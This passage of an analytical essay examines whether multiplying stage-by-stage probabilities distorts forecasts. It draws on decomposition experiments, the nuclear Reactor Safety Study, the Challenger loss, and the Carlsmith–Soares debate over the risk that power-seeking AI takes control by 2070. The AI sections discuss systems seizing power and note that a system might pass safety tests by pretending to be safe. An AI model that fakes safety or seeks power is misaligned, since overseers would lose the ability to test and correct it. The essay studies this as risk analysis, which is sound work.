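Settling the dispute requires experiments that compare both kinds of estimate with the truth. For people, the nearest evidence concerns two events at a time. Tversky and Kahneman report that in earlier studies, people's direct estimates of a conjunction were generally higher than the product of their estimates for one event and for the other given the first. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, looked for the reason by varying whether the events were unique or repeatable and whether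 one caused the other. Her results suggested that people use different strategies to judge conjunctions, so the gap may differ in size between kinds of problem. A higher estimate isn't necessarily worse, and the direct estimate is the better one in the first two rows of the table above.

Language models are easier to test, because a researcher can ask each question in a separate conversation so no answer influences the next. Potash (2026) did this in *Latent Coherence* with seven recent models, using problems whose exact answers he knew. For example, a model reads a news source's reports and past record, then estimates the chance that a claim is true. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance that the source is careful, the chance that the claim is true if the source is careful, and the chance that the claim is true if the source is careless. Averaging the last two estimates, weighted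 by the chance of each kind of source, gives a second estimate for the claim, which should match the first.

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, direct estimates and estimates built from parts differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Other models were less consistent, and neither method was reliably better. On the problems where Gemini 3.8 Flash's two estimates differed most, its direct estimates were off by a factor of about 5.4 in the odds, and those built from parts by about 3.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct estimates were more accurate, off by a factor of about 2.4, compared with about 4.1 for those built from parts.

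Some of Potash's problems asked whether several claims were all true. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give higher direct estimates than their estimates for the individual claims implied, as people do with conjunctions. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give lower ones, so even this error isn't common to all language models.

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested multiplying probabilities, though with only two factors. Two AI classifiers, Jev and Laya, sorted short texts such as customer requests. Each gave probabilities for specific labels directly, and also for broad categories and for the labels within each category. Joy multiplied the category's probability by the label's probability within it, then compared the most probable label under each method. On 1,000 requests with 150 possible labels, multiplying lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised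 Laya's by 21.3. It also lowered Jev's accuracy and raised Laya's on two other sets of texts.

The effect is large, but multiplication may not be the only cause. The direct question had 150 options and the others had 10 or 15, and Laya adjusts its confidence according to the number of options. Choosing the right label more often also doesn't mean the probabilities are more accurate. On one of the other sets, multiplying made Laya right more often, but its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right.

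Longer lists could make estimates less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for probabilities of events based on stock returns, then calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against the answers, which is zero when the probabilities are consistent. The inconsistency grew when the events had richer logical relations to one another, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether direct or multiplied estimates are closer to the truth.

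None of these studies multiplies conditional estimates along a chain of six or more stages and compares both the product and a direct estimate with the truth. A brief search, mostly of recent work on language models, turned up no study that does. These experiments also don't measure how far people revise their views after merely imagining an early success, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's main charge.

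Knockout tournaments could test both, since the results are public and a team has to win every round. One group could estimate a team's chance of winning the title, and another its chance in each round given that it had won the earlier ones. A third group could estimate its chance in a later round after it had actually won the earlier ones, which would show whether imagined wins change people's minds less than real ones. The tournaments should include both strong favourites and weak teams. If noise with a d of 0.1 were the only problem, then over six rounds direct estimates would be closer to the truth when the team's chance in each round was above about 75%, and multiplied estimates would be closer below that.

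## Forecasts and accident estimates checked against outcomes

### Estimating quantities in parts

Most experiments that compare a multiplied estimate with the truth are about quantities, such as the size of a tobacco crop. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business students up to five questions of this kind. About half answered directly, and the others estimated a series of factors. For the number of colour Polaroid films used in the United States in 1970, for example, they estimated the population, the size of an average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the films each owner used and the share that were colour.

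Armstrong and colleagues scored each answer by how many times too high or too low it was, so 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of five when the true value is 10. The split version had the smaller median error in 11 of 13 comparisons, tied in one and had the larger error in one. Splitting helped most on the questions the students knew least about. For the tobacco crop, 64% of the direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split answers. Splitting made almost no difference for the number of American families.

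The researchers had written these breakdowns themselves. When 11 other students had to write their own, they did worse than 11 who used the ready-made ones, though the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. Forecasters usually have to write their own breakdowns.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, got less encouraging results from 280 people and ten new questions. These are six of them:

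| Quantity | Direct answers wrong by a factor of | Split answers wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in the US per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

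Splitting a question into parts improved estimates on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, but worsened them on three of the four with small answers. MacGregor and Armstrong report a typical gain on the large numbers of about 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing the factors gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

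They conclude that splitting an estimate works only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors don't tend to go in the same direction. For example, two factors that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high.

That second condition is a problem for stage-wise estimates. When the stages are likely, a forecaster who tends to estimate probabilities too close to the middle will put all of them too low, so the errors don't cancel. By contrast, someone who overestimates how many families own cameras may underestimate how many films each family uses, and those errors partly cancel.

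These studies support splitting an estimate into factors more strongly when the event is very rare. MacGregor and Armstrong expected direct guesses to fail for tiny numbers as they do for huge ones, and gave the yearly chance of dying from botulism as an example. The case for multiplying probabilities is therefore stronger for forecasting a reactor meltdown this year than for forecasting an election winner, provided the factors allow for shared causes.

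### What forecasters say, and what one surprise can show

In the online discussion of a draft of Carlsmith's report on AI risk, one forecaster said that good forecasters often break questions into stages, though the longest chain this person could recall using had four. The reason given was that people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen in world politics and overreact to early signs of it. After a border clash, for instance, a forecaster might ask how likely the clash is to lead to mobilisation, and how likely mobilisation is to lead to war. This usually lowers the estimate for war, and this forecaster considered the lower figure more accurate. The same person warned that listing several routes that each seem fairly plausible can make an outcome look too likely.

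In *Superforecasting* (2015), a book about the most accurate people in a large forecasting tournament, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner also recommend breaking problems down. But those people had other good habits, such as revising their forecasts often. Tournaments usually score the final probability, not the method, so the results don't show how much breaking problems down contributed to accuracy.

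A method that lowers estimates will also score well on any set of questions where people start too high. If forecasters give an average of 20% to events that happen 10% of the time, halving every forecast would remove the bias without any analysis. The same halving would make forecasts less accurate on questions about outcomes that usually happen.

People often judge a method by one memorable failure. Suppose a forecaster multiplies her stage probabilities and gets 2%, a rival says 10%, and the event happens. This is real evidence for the rival's figure, because the rival gave the event five times the probability. If the event had not happened, that would have been very weak evidence for the lower figure, because the two forecasters gave that result probabilities of 98% and 90%.

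How the case was chosen also matters. If someone correctly gives each of 50 independent events a 2% chance, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will happen, and people will remember that one. Trump's nomination became an example in this way, because it was a surprise. To test the method, we would need to collect all the forecasts people made with it. Out of 500 events given a 2% chance, about ten should happen. If 50 did, either the method or the people using it would be at fault.

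### From a broken pipe to a melted core

Nuclear engineers have more reason to multiply probabilities than political forecasters do, because they need to estimate the chances of accidents that have never happened. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts, who put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

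The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975 tried to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed the work with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. It took three years and cost $3 million, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. One, the event tree, starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). The tree branches according to whether the emergency cooling works. If it fails, the core melts, and the tree branches again according to whether the containment building holds. Each branch has a probability, and the chain rule gives the probability of a whole path.

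A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes, and can supply the probability for one of those branches. Suppose the emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if a valve they share sticks. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, so if the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. The valve sticks 5 times in 10,000, so the cooling fails about 6 times in 10,000. If a pipe breaks once per 1,000 reactor-years, the core melts this way about 6 times in 10 million reactor-years.

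The analyst repeats this for every other way an accident could start, such as a power cut, and adds up the stage-wise estimates for all the known routes to a melted core. This deals with omitted routes better than a single list of stages does, but a real plant has far too many possible sequences for anyone to check them all.

The study put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record could rule out only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor per year, so confidence in the study's much lower estimate had to come from the calculation.

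### Barriers that fail together

Suppose a plant has three barriers against an accident, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. But if a fire also knocks out all three at once 1 time in 10,000, the chance that they all fail rises to about 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundred times higher. Engineers call the failure of several barriers from a single cause a common-cause failure.

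Testing the barriers one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because the fire raises each barrier's failure rate only from 1% to about 1.01%. A fourth barrier wouldn't help if the fire disabled it too. But if the engineers protected one of the three from the fire, the total would fall to about two in a million.

Ignoring a shared cause can make a candidate who needs several victories look weaker than he is. The same mistake makes a plant look safer than it is when the stages are failures of barriers, because the outcome is then an accident. Any argument that a system is safe because several protections would all have to fail is open to this error, including arguments in modern safety cases. If engineers instead multiply the chances that 50 essential parts will all work, the error makes the system look less reliable than it is.

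Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, used the same three 1-in-100 failures to explain that engineers like independent barriers because partial failures happen often enough to study. In 10,000 demands, each barrier would fail about 100 times, while the chance of a full accident would be only 1%. If the barriers share a common cause of failure, a full accident could happen before any partial failure gives warning.

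On 22 March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the seal around electrical cables. The plant had broken rules about keeping the cables of backup systems apart, and the fire disabled equipment that should have failed independently. Seven of the eleven valves that relieved the reactor's pressure failed early, and operators lost control of the other four after five and a half hours. The only remaining source of cooling water was a pump designed for another purpose and too small to keep up for long. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

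Rasmussen's team later calculated that the fire had a 1 in 300 chance of leading to a core melt. Lewis and colleagues didn't trust the calculation. It treated the moment when the last four valves failed as random, which implied a 63% chance that they would fail earlier than they did. In fact they had stopped because the air tank that operated them ran out. By the same reasoning, as the reviewers point out, a car that went 250 miles on one full tank might well go 500 on the next. (The formula gives that about a 14% chance.)

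Even a 1 in 300 chance of a melt is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that fires added very little to the total risk. With one such fire in about 300 reactor-years, that chance gives about 1 melt in 90,000 reactor-years, which is over a fifth of the study's estimate for all causes combined.

A single fire is a poor basis for estimating a rate, though. Lewis and colleagues warned that when many rare events are possible, one of them is quite likely to happen. A bridge player who is dealt thirteen spades gets into the newspapers, although any other particular hand is just as improbable. They said they didn't know enough about the fire to tell whether this applied.

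### One in a billion

Rasmussen's team knew about common-cause failures, but their way of allowing for them was one of the most criticised parts of the study. In one calculation, they estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. The lowest plausible figure, they decided, was one in a trillion, which assumes the rods fail independently. For the highest, they assumed a 1% chance that all three fail when one does, which gives one in a million. Their final estimate was the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion.

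Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They thought the figure for independent rods was absurdly low, and saw no reason to treat the two extremes as equally far from the truth. Someone who thought both models equally likely to be right should take their ordinary average, for the same reason that the bill's supporters should average over whether the leadership backs it. That gives about one in two million, 500 times the team's answer. An implausibly low figure can pull the geometric mean down by orders of magnitude, but the ordinary average of two estimates is always at least half the higher one.

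A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany had found the entire shutdown system out of action. Counting this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, and assuming monthly tests, Lewis and colleagues calculated that the system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, which is four or five times the study's estimate. Their figure is based on an actual failure, but only one, so it is very uncertain.

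Overall, they still called the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, because the study had errors in both directions. It dealt poorly with common-cause failures and might have missed some important accident sequences. But it also used cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation and made too little allowance for operators improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry.

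The reviewers were sure only that the study had understated its uncertainty, which it gave as a factor of five. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, also doubted that such a calculation could ever give high confidence that the risk of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. The NRC accepted that outside experts had not reviewed the study properly and withdrew any endorsement of its executive summary.

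Researchers for the electricity industry were less worried. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, which compares the review with earlier work for the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study's results were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compares the core-melt figure with operating experience and concludes that the figure can't be an underestimate.

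### The reactors' record

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) had already challenged the official study, so the accident may seem to prove the critics right.

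One accident isn't strong evidence that the study's core-melt figure was wrong. The United States has had around 100 reactors for most of the half-century since the study, or very roughly 4,500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 20%. The record is too short to pin down the true rate, since one accident in 4,500 reactor-years is statistically compatible with anything from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 180,000.

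The accident also supports the study in one respect, because the trees had identified the right kind of accident even though nobody could be sure of the total risk. Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks and human errors contributed a lot to that total, and Three Mile Island involved both. Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators weren't giving these findings enough weight.

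Reactors worldwide have run for very roughly 20,000 reactor-years since the study, so its estimate predicts about one core melt. There have been five, not counting smaller partial melts: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. If all five were independent, the chance of at least five when one is expected would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami led to all three melts at Fukushima. Counting them as one accident leaves three accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 8%, so the record is much weaker evidence against the estimate. Overlooking a common cause can therefore distort the check of an estimate as well as the estimate itself.

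The worldwide accident record is also an imperfect test of the Rasmussen team's estimate. The team studied two American reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100 similar ones, while Chernobyl was a very different design. Their work also led operators to reduce the risk it had estimated. The largest contributor to the melt risk in one of the two reactors was a check valve problem, and by 1978 operators had dealt with it in the reactors it affected.

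The real rate worldwide was probably higher than 1 in 20,000, perhaps by a factor of three to five. That is a serious error for a safety estimate, but far smaller than the hundredfold error in the three-barrier example. It may have been smaller partly because the study's total included many sequences that depended less on independent backups. The mistakes in the other direction must also have offset some of the error.

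### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

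Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of a loss within 25 flights is 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and 1 in 4,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. The accident favours the engineers' figure by almost 900 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 for the forecaster who said 10% against the one who said 2%. A single surprising event can nearly settle a dispute when the rival probabilities are a thousandfold apart. Selecting the case because it was a surprise matters much less here, since there were not many similar programmes from which to pick out such an early loss.

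Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003, and the shuttles stopped flying in 2011 after two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more in that many flights was 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate.

Feynman's comparison doesn't show that the managers got their figure by multiplying, so it counts against unsupported tiny probabilities more than against stage-wise estimates. But the joint that failed on Challenger shows how a backup can make such a figure look reasonable. Each joint in the shuttle's solid rockets had two rubber seals, the second in case the first leaked. If each seal failed once in 1,000 flights, a manager who assumed the failures were independent would expect both to fail once in a million flights. But the failures weren't independent, because the unusual cold on the morning of the launch stiffened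 both seals.

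## Carlsmith's six premises and the objection to them

### The argument

Joe Carlsmith produced the best-known stage-by-stage estimate of catastrophe from AI while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

Carlsmith is concerned with what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people.

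Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
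| 4. Some APS systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By an existential catastrophe, he means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be.

The two 40% figures lower the product most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will meet. They can restrict those situations and test the system beforehand. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but only if it had a reason to pretend and nobody caught it.

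Premise 5 refers to a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still very far from the end of human control. Carlsmith thought the outlook would be dire by that point, but that people might still bring the systems under control.

Carlsmith gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out to be less useful than they seem. Collections of specialised systems, none of them APS systems, might do most tasks instead.

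### Carlsmith's own doubts

Carlsmith said his estimate was unstable, moving between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In an online comment on the draft, he wrote that putting low and high values into all six premises gave answers from 0.1% to 40%. Six equal probabilities multiply to about 0.1% if each is 32%, and to about 40% if each is 86%. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen above 10%.

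Modest increases in the premises' probabilities double the original figure. If the 65% premises rise to 75%, the 40% premises to 46% and the 80% premise to 92%, the product is just over 10%.

The report also discusses the multiple-stage fallacy and lists much the same worries as Yudkowsky: failing to condition properly on earlier stages, being reluctant to give very high probabilities, and omitting other routes to the outcome. Carlsmith accepted that his premises omitted some routes, which made 5% a lower bound, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for them.

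He also pointed out that reducing an argument to very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen for the conclusion to be true. A bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. He even thought it might be valuable to expand the argument into many more premises, the opposite of what his critics wanted.

As a partial check, his appendix restates the argument with three premises:

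- APS systems become possible and affordable (65%).
- Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%).
- The unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is 4.6%, almost the same as before. If Carlsmith had put every premise near 50%, the shorter list would have given an answer about eight times higher. The close match is weak evidence against a bias, though, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises and deliberately made the two sets of numbers consistent.

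### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He praised its reasoning and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought it was far higher.

Soares objected partly to the method. If someone splits an argument into n steps and tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each, the answer will tend toward 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. Six steps give 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean, and worried that the report's probabilities mostly reflected the multiple-stage fallacy.

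That coincidence proves little, because a range as wide as 1.6% to 12.5% includes the answers of many people who are moderately worried about AI for good reasons. Carlsmith's six factors also have a geometric mean of 61%, not 50%.

The pull toward the middle explains even less of his answer. If his stated probabilities are noisy in the way Costello and Watts describe, with a tenth of the remembered cases misread, correcting for the noise raises each 65% to 69% but lowers each 40% to 37.5%, because 40% is already below the middle. The product rises only from 5.1% to about 5.8%. It would still be about 5.8% with the much higher noise that Costello and Watts found in their experiment. This is only a rough check, because their formula is an unreliable way to correct a forecast. But if 40% should really be 90%, a pull toward the middle can't be the reason, because it wouldn't have moved the figure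 below 50%.

Soares's own probabilities for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six premises he quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the difference as a sign that even he had not raised the later probabilities enough.

The effect he was describing does appear in his own estimates. He treats strong incentives as certain, so premise 3 on the long list makes almost the same claim as premise 2 on the short one, yet he gave them 90% and 95% respectively. Doubling the number of premises lowered his answer by a tenth, which is far too little to explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his 77%.

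### Whether the later premises should be nearly certain

Soares also argued that probabilities should become extreme as a forecaster moves down the list. Predictions about the future are usually wrong, so if the first two stages that someone wrote down in advance do happen, that person probably understood something important, and an underlying cause probably makes the remaining stages likely. By the end, he thought, the conditional probabilities should be so high that splitting the argument further could hardly lower the overall probability.

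This is the same point as in the example of the bill, where passing four votes made it nearly certain to pass the last two. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested that the shared cause might be very rapid progress in AI, general incompetence in how the world responds, or Eliezer Yudkowsky being right about AI. But he saw no obvious link between how hard it is to make AI safe, when it arrives and how well society reacts. Someone could learn that APS systems will arrive early without learning much about whether they will seek power.

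Poor conditioning could have lowered Carlsmith's estimate only to a limited extent. If he had judged each premise on its own, ignoring the earlier ones, the probability that all six hold could be at most 40%, the lowest probability he gave any premise. That is eight times his answer, so the objection could matter a great deal. But 40% is still only about half of Soares's 77%, and reaching it would require premises 3 and 5 to be true in exactly the same cases. To reach 77%, Carlsmith would have to raise his probabilities for the premises themselves.

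Carlsmith also offered a two-step argument, in which sufficiently advanced AI arrives by 2070 and Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about how likely catastrophe then is. This makes the suspected shared cause an explicit part of the argument and gives a useful test of Carlsmith's estimate. If Soares's picture of AI implies a 69% risk, a total of 5.1% is consistent with at most a 7% chance that the picture is right. Someone who gives it a 20% chance should put the total at 14% or more.

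The test doesn't show how much credit Soares deserves. Carlsmith also disliked assigning probabilities to probabilities, and suggested asking instead what he would believe after thinking longer about the question. But someone can easily judge six premises one by one without noticing that their product allows almost no weight for a view they claim to take seriously.

### Asking about survival instead

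Carlsmith's appendix also states the argument in positive terms. Before 2070, either it won't be possible to build APS systems, or there won't be strong incentives to, or it won't be much harder to make them safe, and so on. Any one of these would avoid the catastrophe he describes, and he puts the chance that at least one holds at about 95%.

Soares replied that restating the argument positively did not answer his objection. In the positive version, any one of six claims is enough for survival, so being reasonably uncertain about each pushes the chance of survival toward 63 in 64, which leaves the same 1 in 64 for catastrophe. If the original product is too low, the restated chance of survival is too high by the same amount.

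He was right about that, but Carlsmith had a different bias in mind. Some people think scepticism is a virtue and give any claim a low probability. If such a person gives every premise 30%, the chance of catastrophe comes out below 0.1% when the six premises are stated negatively and at 12% when they are stated positively. Restating the premises would therefore reveal that kind of scepticism, though not a habit of answering 50%.

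Soares wanted a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. As an example, he suggested that we need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. He stressed that these weren't his own numbers. The same cautious style of estimating had earlier given a 5% chance of catastrophe.

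Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that humanity doesn't clearly need all three conditions. We might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and researchers who aren't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. The example omits these routes to survival. If humanity would survive half the time when at least one condition is missing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 77.5% to 39%.

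So the survival list has the same weakness as the catastrophe list, because each product is at best a lower bound on the probability of its outcome. Someone who accepted both would know only that the chance of catastrophe is between about 5% and 77.5%.

Even so, this is the most useful part of Soares's review, because it exposes an assumption that is unstated in the original list. Anyone who accepts the three survival probabilities and also believes in a 5% risk has to think that humanity would survive about 93% of the time when at least one of those conditions is missing. Carlsmith never said that he accepted the three probabilities, but a forecaster who finds both lists plausible and the 93% implausible has to revise at least one estimate in the lists.

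### Carlsmith's defence of splitting

Carlsmith's main reply was that arguments have a true degree of conjunctiveness. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several separate unlikely events, so anyone judging it should multiply their probabilities. Other predictions look like long lists only because of how they were written. A good formulation lists exactly as many separate requirements as the argument has. Working out how many there are takes judgement, which a general rule against splitting can't replace.

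He thought a good formulation should also turn shared causes into premises. If Trump's chances in 2016 depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he was one, then add the probability that he would win without being one. This is good advice, and the supporters of the bill got the right answer by reasoning this way. Carlsmith's six premises instead list what has to happen, though Carlsmith told Soares that he hoped to do more with versions built around shared causes.

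Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought Carlsmith had reversed the two, because survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right.

Carlsmith regarded three premises as close to the minimum: AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it and lose everything as a result. Reasonable people can doubt each of these for different reasons, so he rejected the suggestion that he had lengthened the argument to get a low probability. That objection is weak here because premises 4, 5 and 6, unlike some of Silver's six stages, are stages that almost any such catastrophe would have to pass through.

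Carlsmith also doubted that the routes his premises omit made up anything like half the risk. If they did, his total would rise from 5% to about 10%. The likeliest omitted routes he could think of were someone building APS systems without strong incentives to, perhaps out of scientific curiosity, and people failing at safety even though it is easy. Soares thought mainly of developers accidentally deploying dangerous systems that don't look attractive to use.

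### What they disagreed about

Carlsmith tried to explain the difference between their answers by saying that he was somewhat more optimistic than Soares about many separate things. He therefore gave several premises that Soares put above 90% a significant chance of being false, and together these chances lowered his final estimate.

Their exchange supports his point. On premise 1, Soares argued that researchers had probably made more progress in the previous fifty years than they still needed to make. Carlsmith thought AI might be like copying a human brain in software, where decades of impressive neuroscience may still have left researchers less than halfway.

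The gap was wider on premise 3. Soares said that hoping AI will be easy to make safe is like a programmer hoping his code won't have bugs. He expected developers to have very little time after building a dangerous system before someone used one. Carlsmith expected years of work with increasingly capable systems, with researchers learning something about the real problem from each. He also gave some probability to AI systems simply doing what people train them to do.

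On premise 5, Soares thought that few systems could cause a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, and that progress might pass through that range too quickly for anyone to get a warning. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this argument and said he was thinking of revising his number to reflect a stronger link between the two levels of harm. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%. The objection about conditioning clearly applies to this factor.

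They also disagreed about how people would respond to a warning. Soares called the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks and said the world would ignore it. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly convincing, but pointed out that much smaller disasters, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. He thought an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it could lead to research bans and threats of war against countries that kept building such systems. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but didn't expect events to happen that way.

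None of these disagreements is about multiplying the stage probabilities, and two people could have had the same argument about pandemics and nuclear accidents without splitting the question into stages.

### Avoiding a catastrophe or reaching safety

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, made a related complaint about its framing. The premises describe how a catastrophe might happen, so readers think about avoiding one. Lifland thought it would be better to ask how humanity could reach a state in which such a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In such a state, for example, the leading developers might have agreed to slow down and be using weaker AI systems to stop anyone else from building dangerous ones. He compared this approach to a board game, where players aim for a strong position instead of only trying not to lose.

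He expected Carlsmith's framing to lower people's estimates because it makes them picture one AI system, or one group of systems, getting out of control. But one careful developer isn't enough, because the danger remains as long as anyone else can build an unsafe system.

Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a system that seeks power in harmful ways. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases such a system is 64%, rather than the 5% a reader would get by picturing a typical developer. If they all rely on the same safety method, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chance is 5%. Premise 4 requires only that some systems cause the damage, so any one developer's failure can make it true, even though the argument needs all six premises to be true.

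Carlsmith answered that asking about a good future in general was too broad for his report, because it would bring in the misuse of safe AI, other threats to humanity, and outcomes that are mediocre but not catastrophic. He agreed that the report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys systems that take power. Lifland replied that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable.

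Lifland's criticism is fair, but his framing can mislead in the other direction. Asking whether each of 20 developers will stay safe can lead people to multiply many survival chances together, as Harms did to get a 63% chance of extinction from a 1% risk per year. Under either framing, the answer depends on how correlated the developers' failures are.

### The quarrel over 80%

The report came up again in 2025, in response to a blog post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris (2025) argued that people who seek modest changes at AI companies are under more pressure to get their facts right than people who campaign for radical ones. Yudkowsky asked in a comment how moderates had come to believe things like Carlsmith's estimate, which he said "involved only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic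 AI".

Another commenter replied that this was false, because the 80% was for strong incentives, not for whether anyone would try, and it referred to APS systems, which have a much stricter definition than "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter still agreed with him that the report suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy, and would have put the premise at about 90%.

A third participant offered to bet against even 90%. He suggested that spending more than $1 billion a year toward the goal would count as a strong incentive, and had trouble imagining a definition that the world didn't already meet. The commenter answered that he meant a much larger incentive. He had no doubt that people would pay over $50 billion for a powerful APS system right away, but he was less sure the incentive would still exist when such systems became feasible, because by then some other kind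 of AI might do the same work better. On reflection he moved to about 95%.

Carlsmith doesn't specify how strong an incentive has to be, but he does say that incentives can be indirect. If people want tables and only flammable tables can be built, there are incentives to build flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer safer ones. On that reading, premise 2 is true if APS systems are the most efficient way to get work done, and a probability of 80% looks low.

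Raising premise 2 from 80% to 100%, with the other premises unchanged, raises the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. Even if the strong incentives that premise describes clearly exist today, that is weak evidence about who reasons well, because it favors someone who gave them 100% over someone who gave them 80% by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1.

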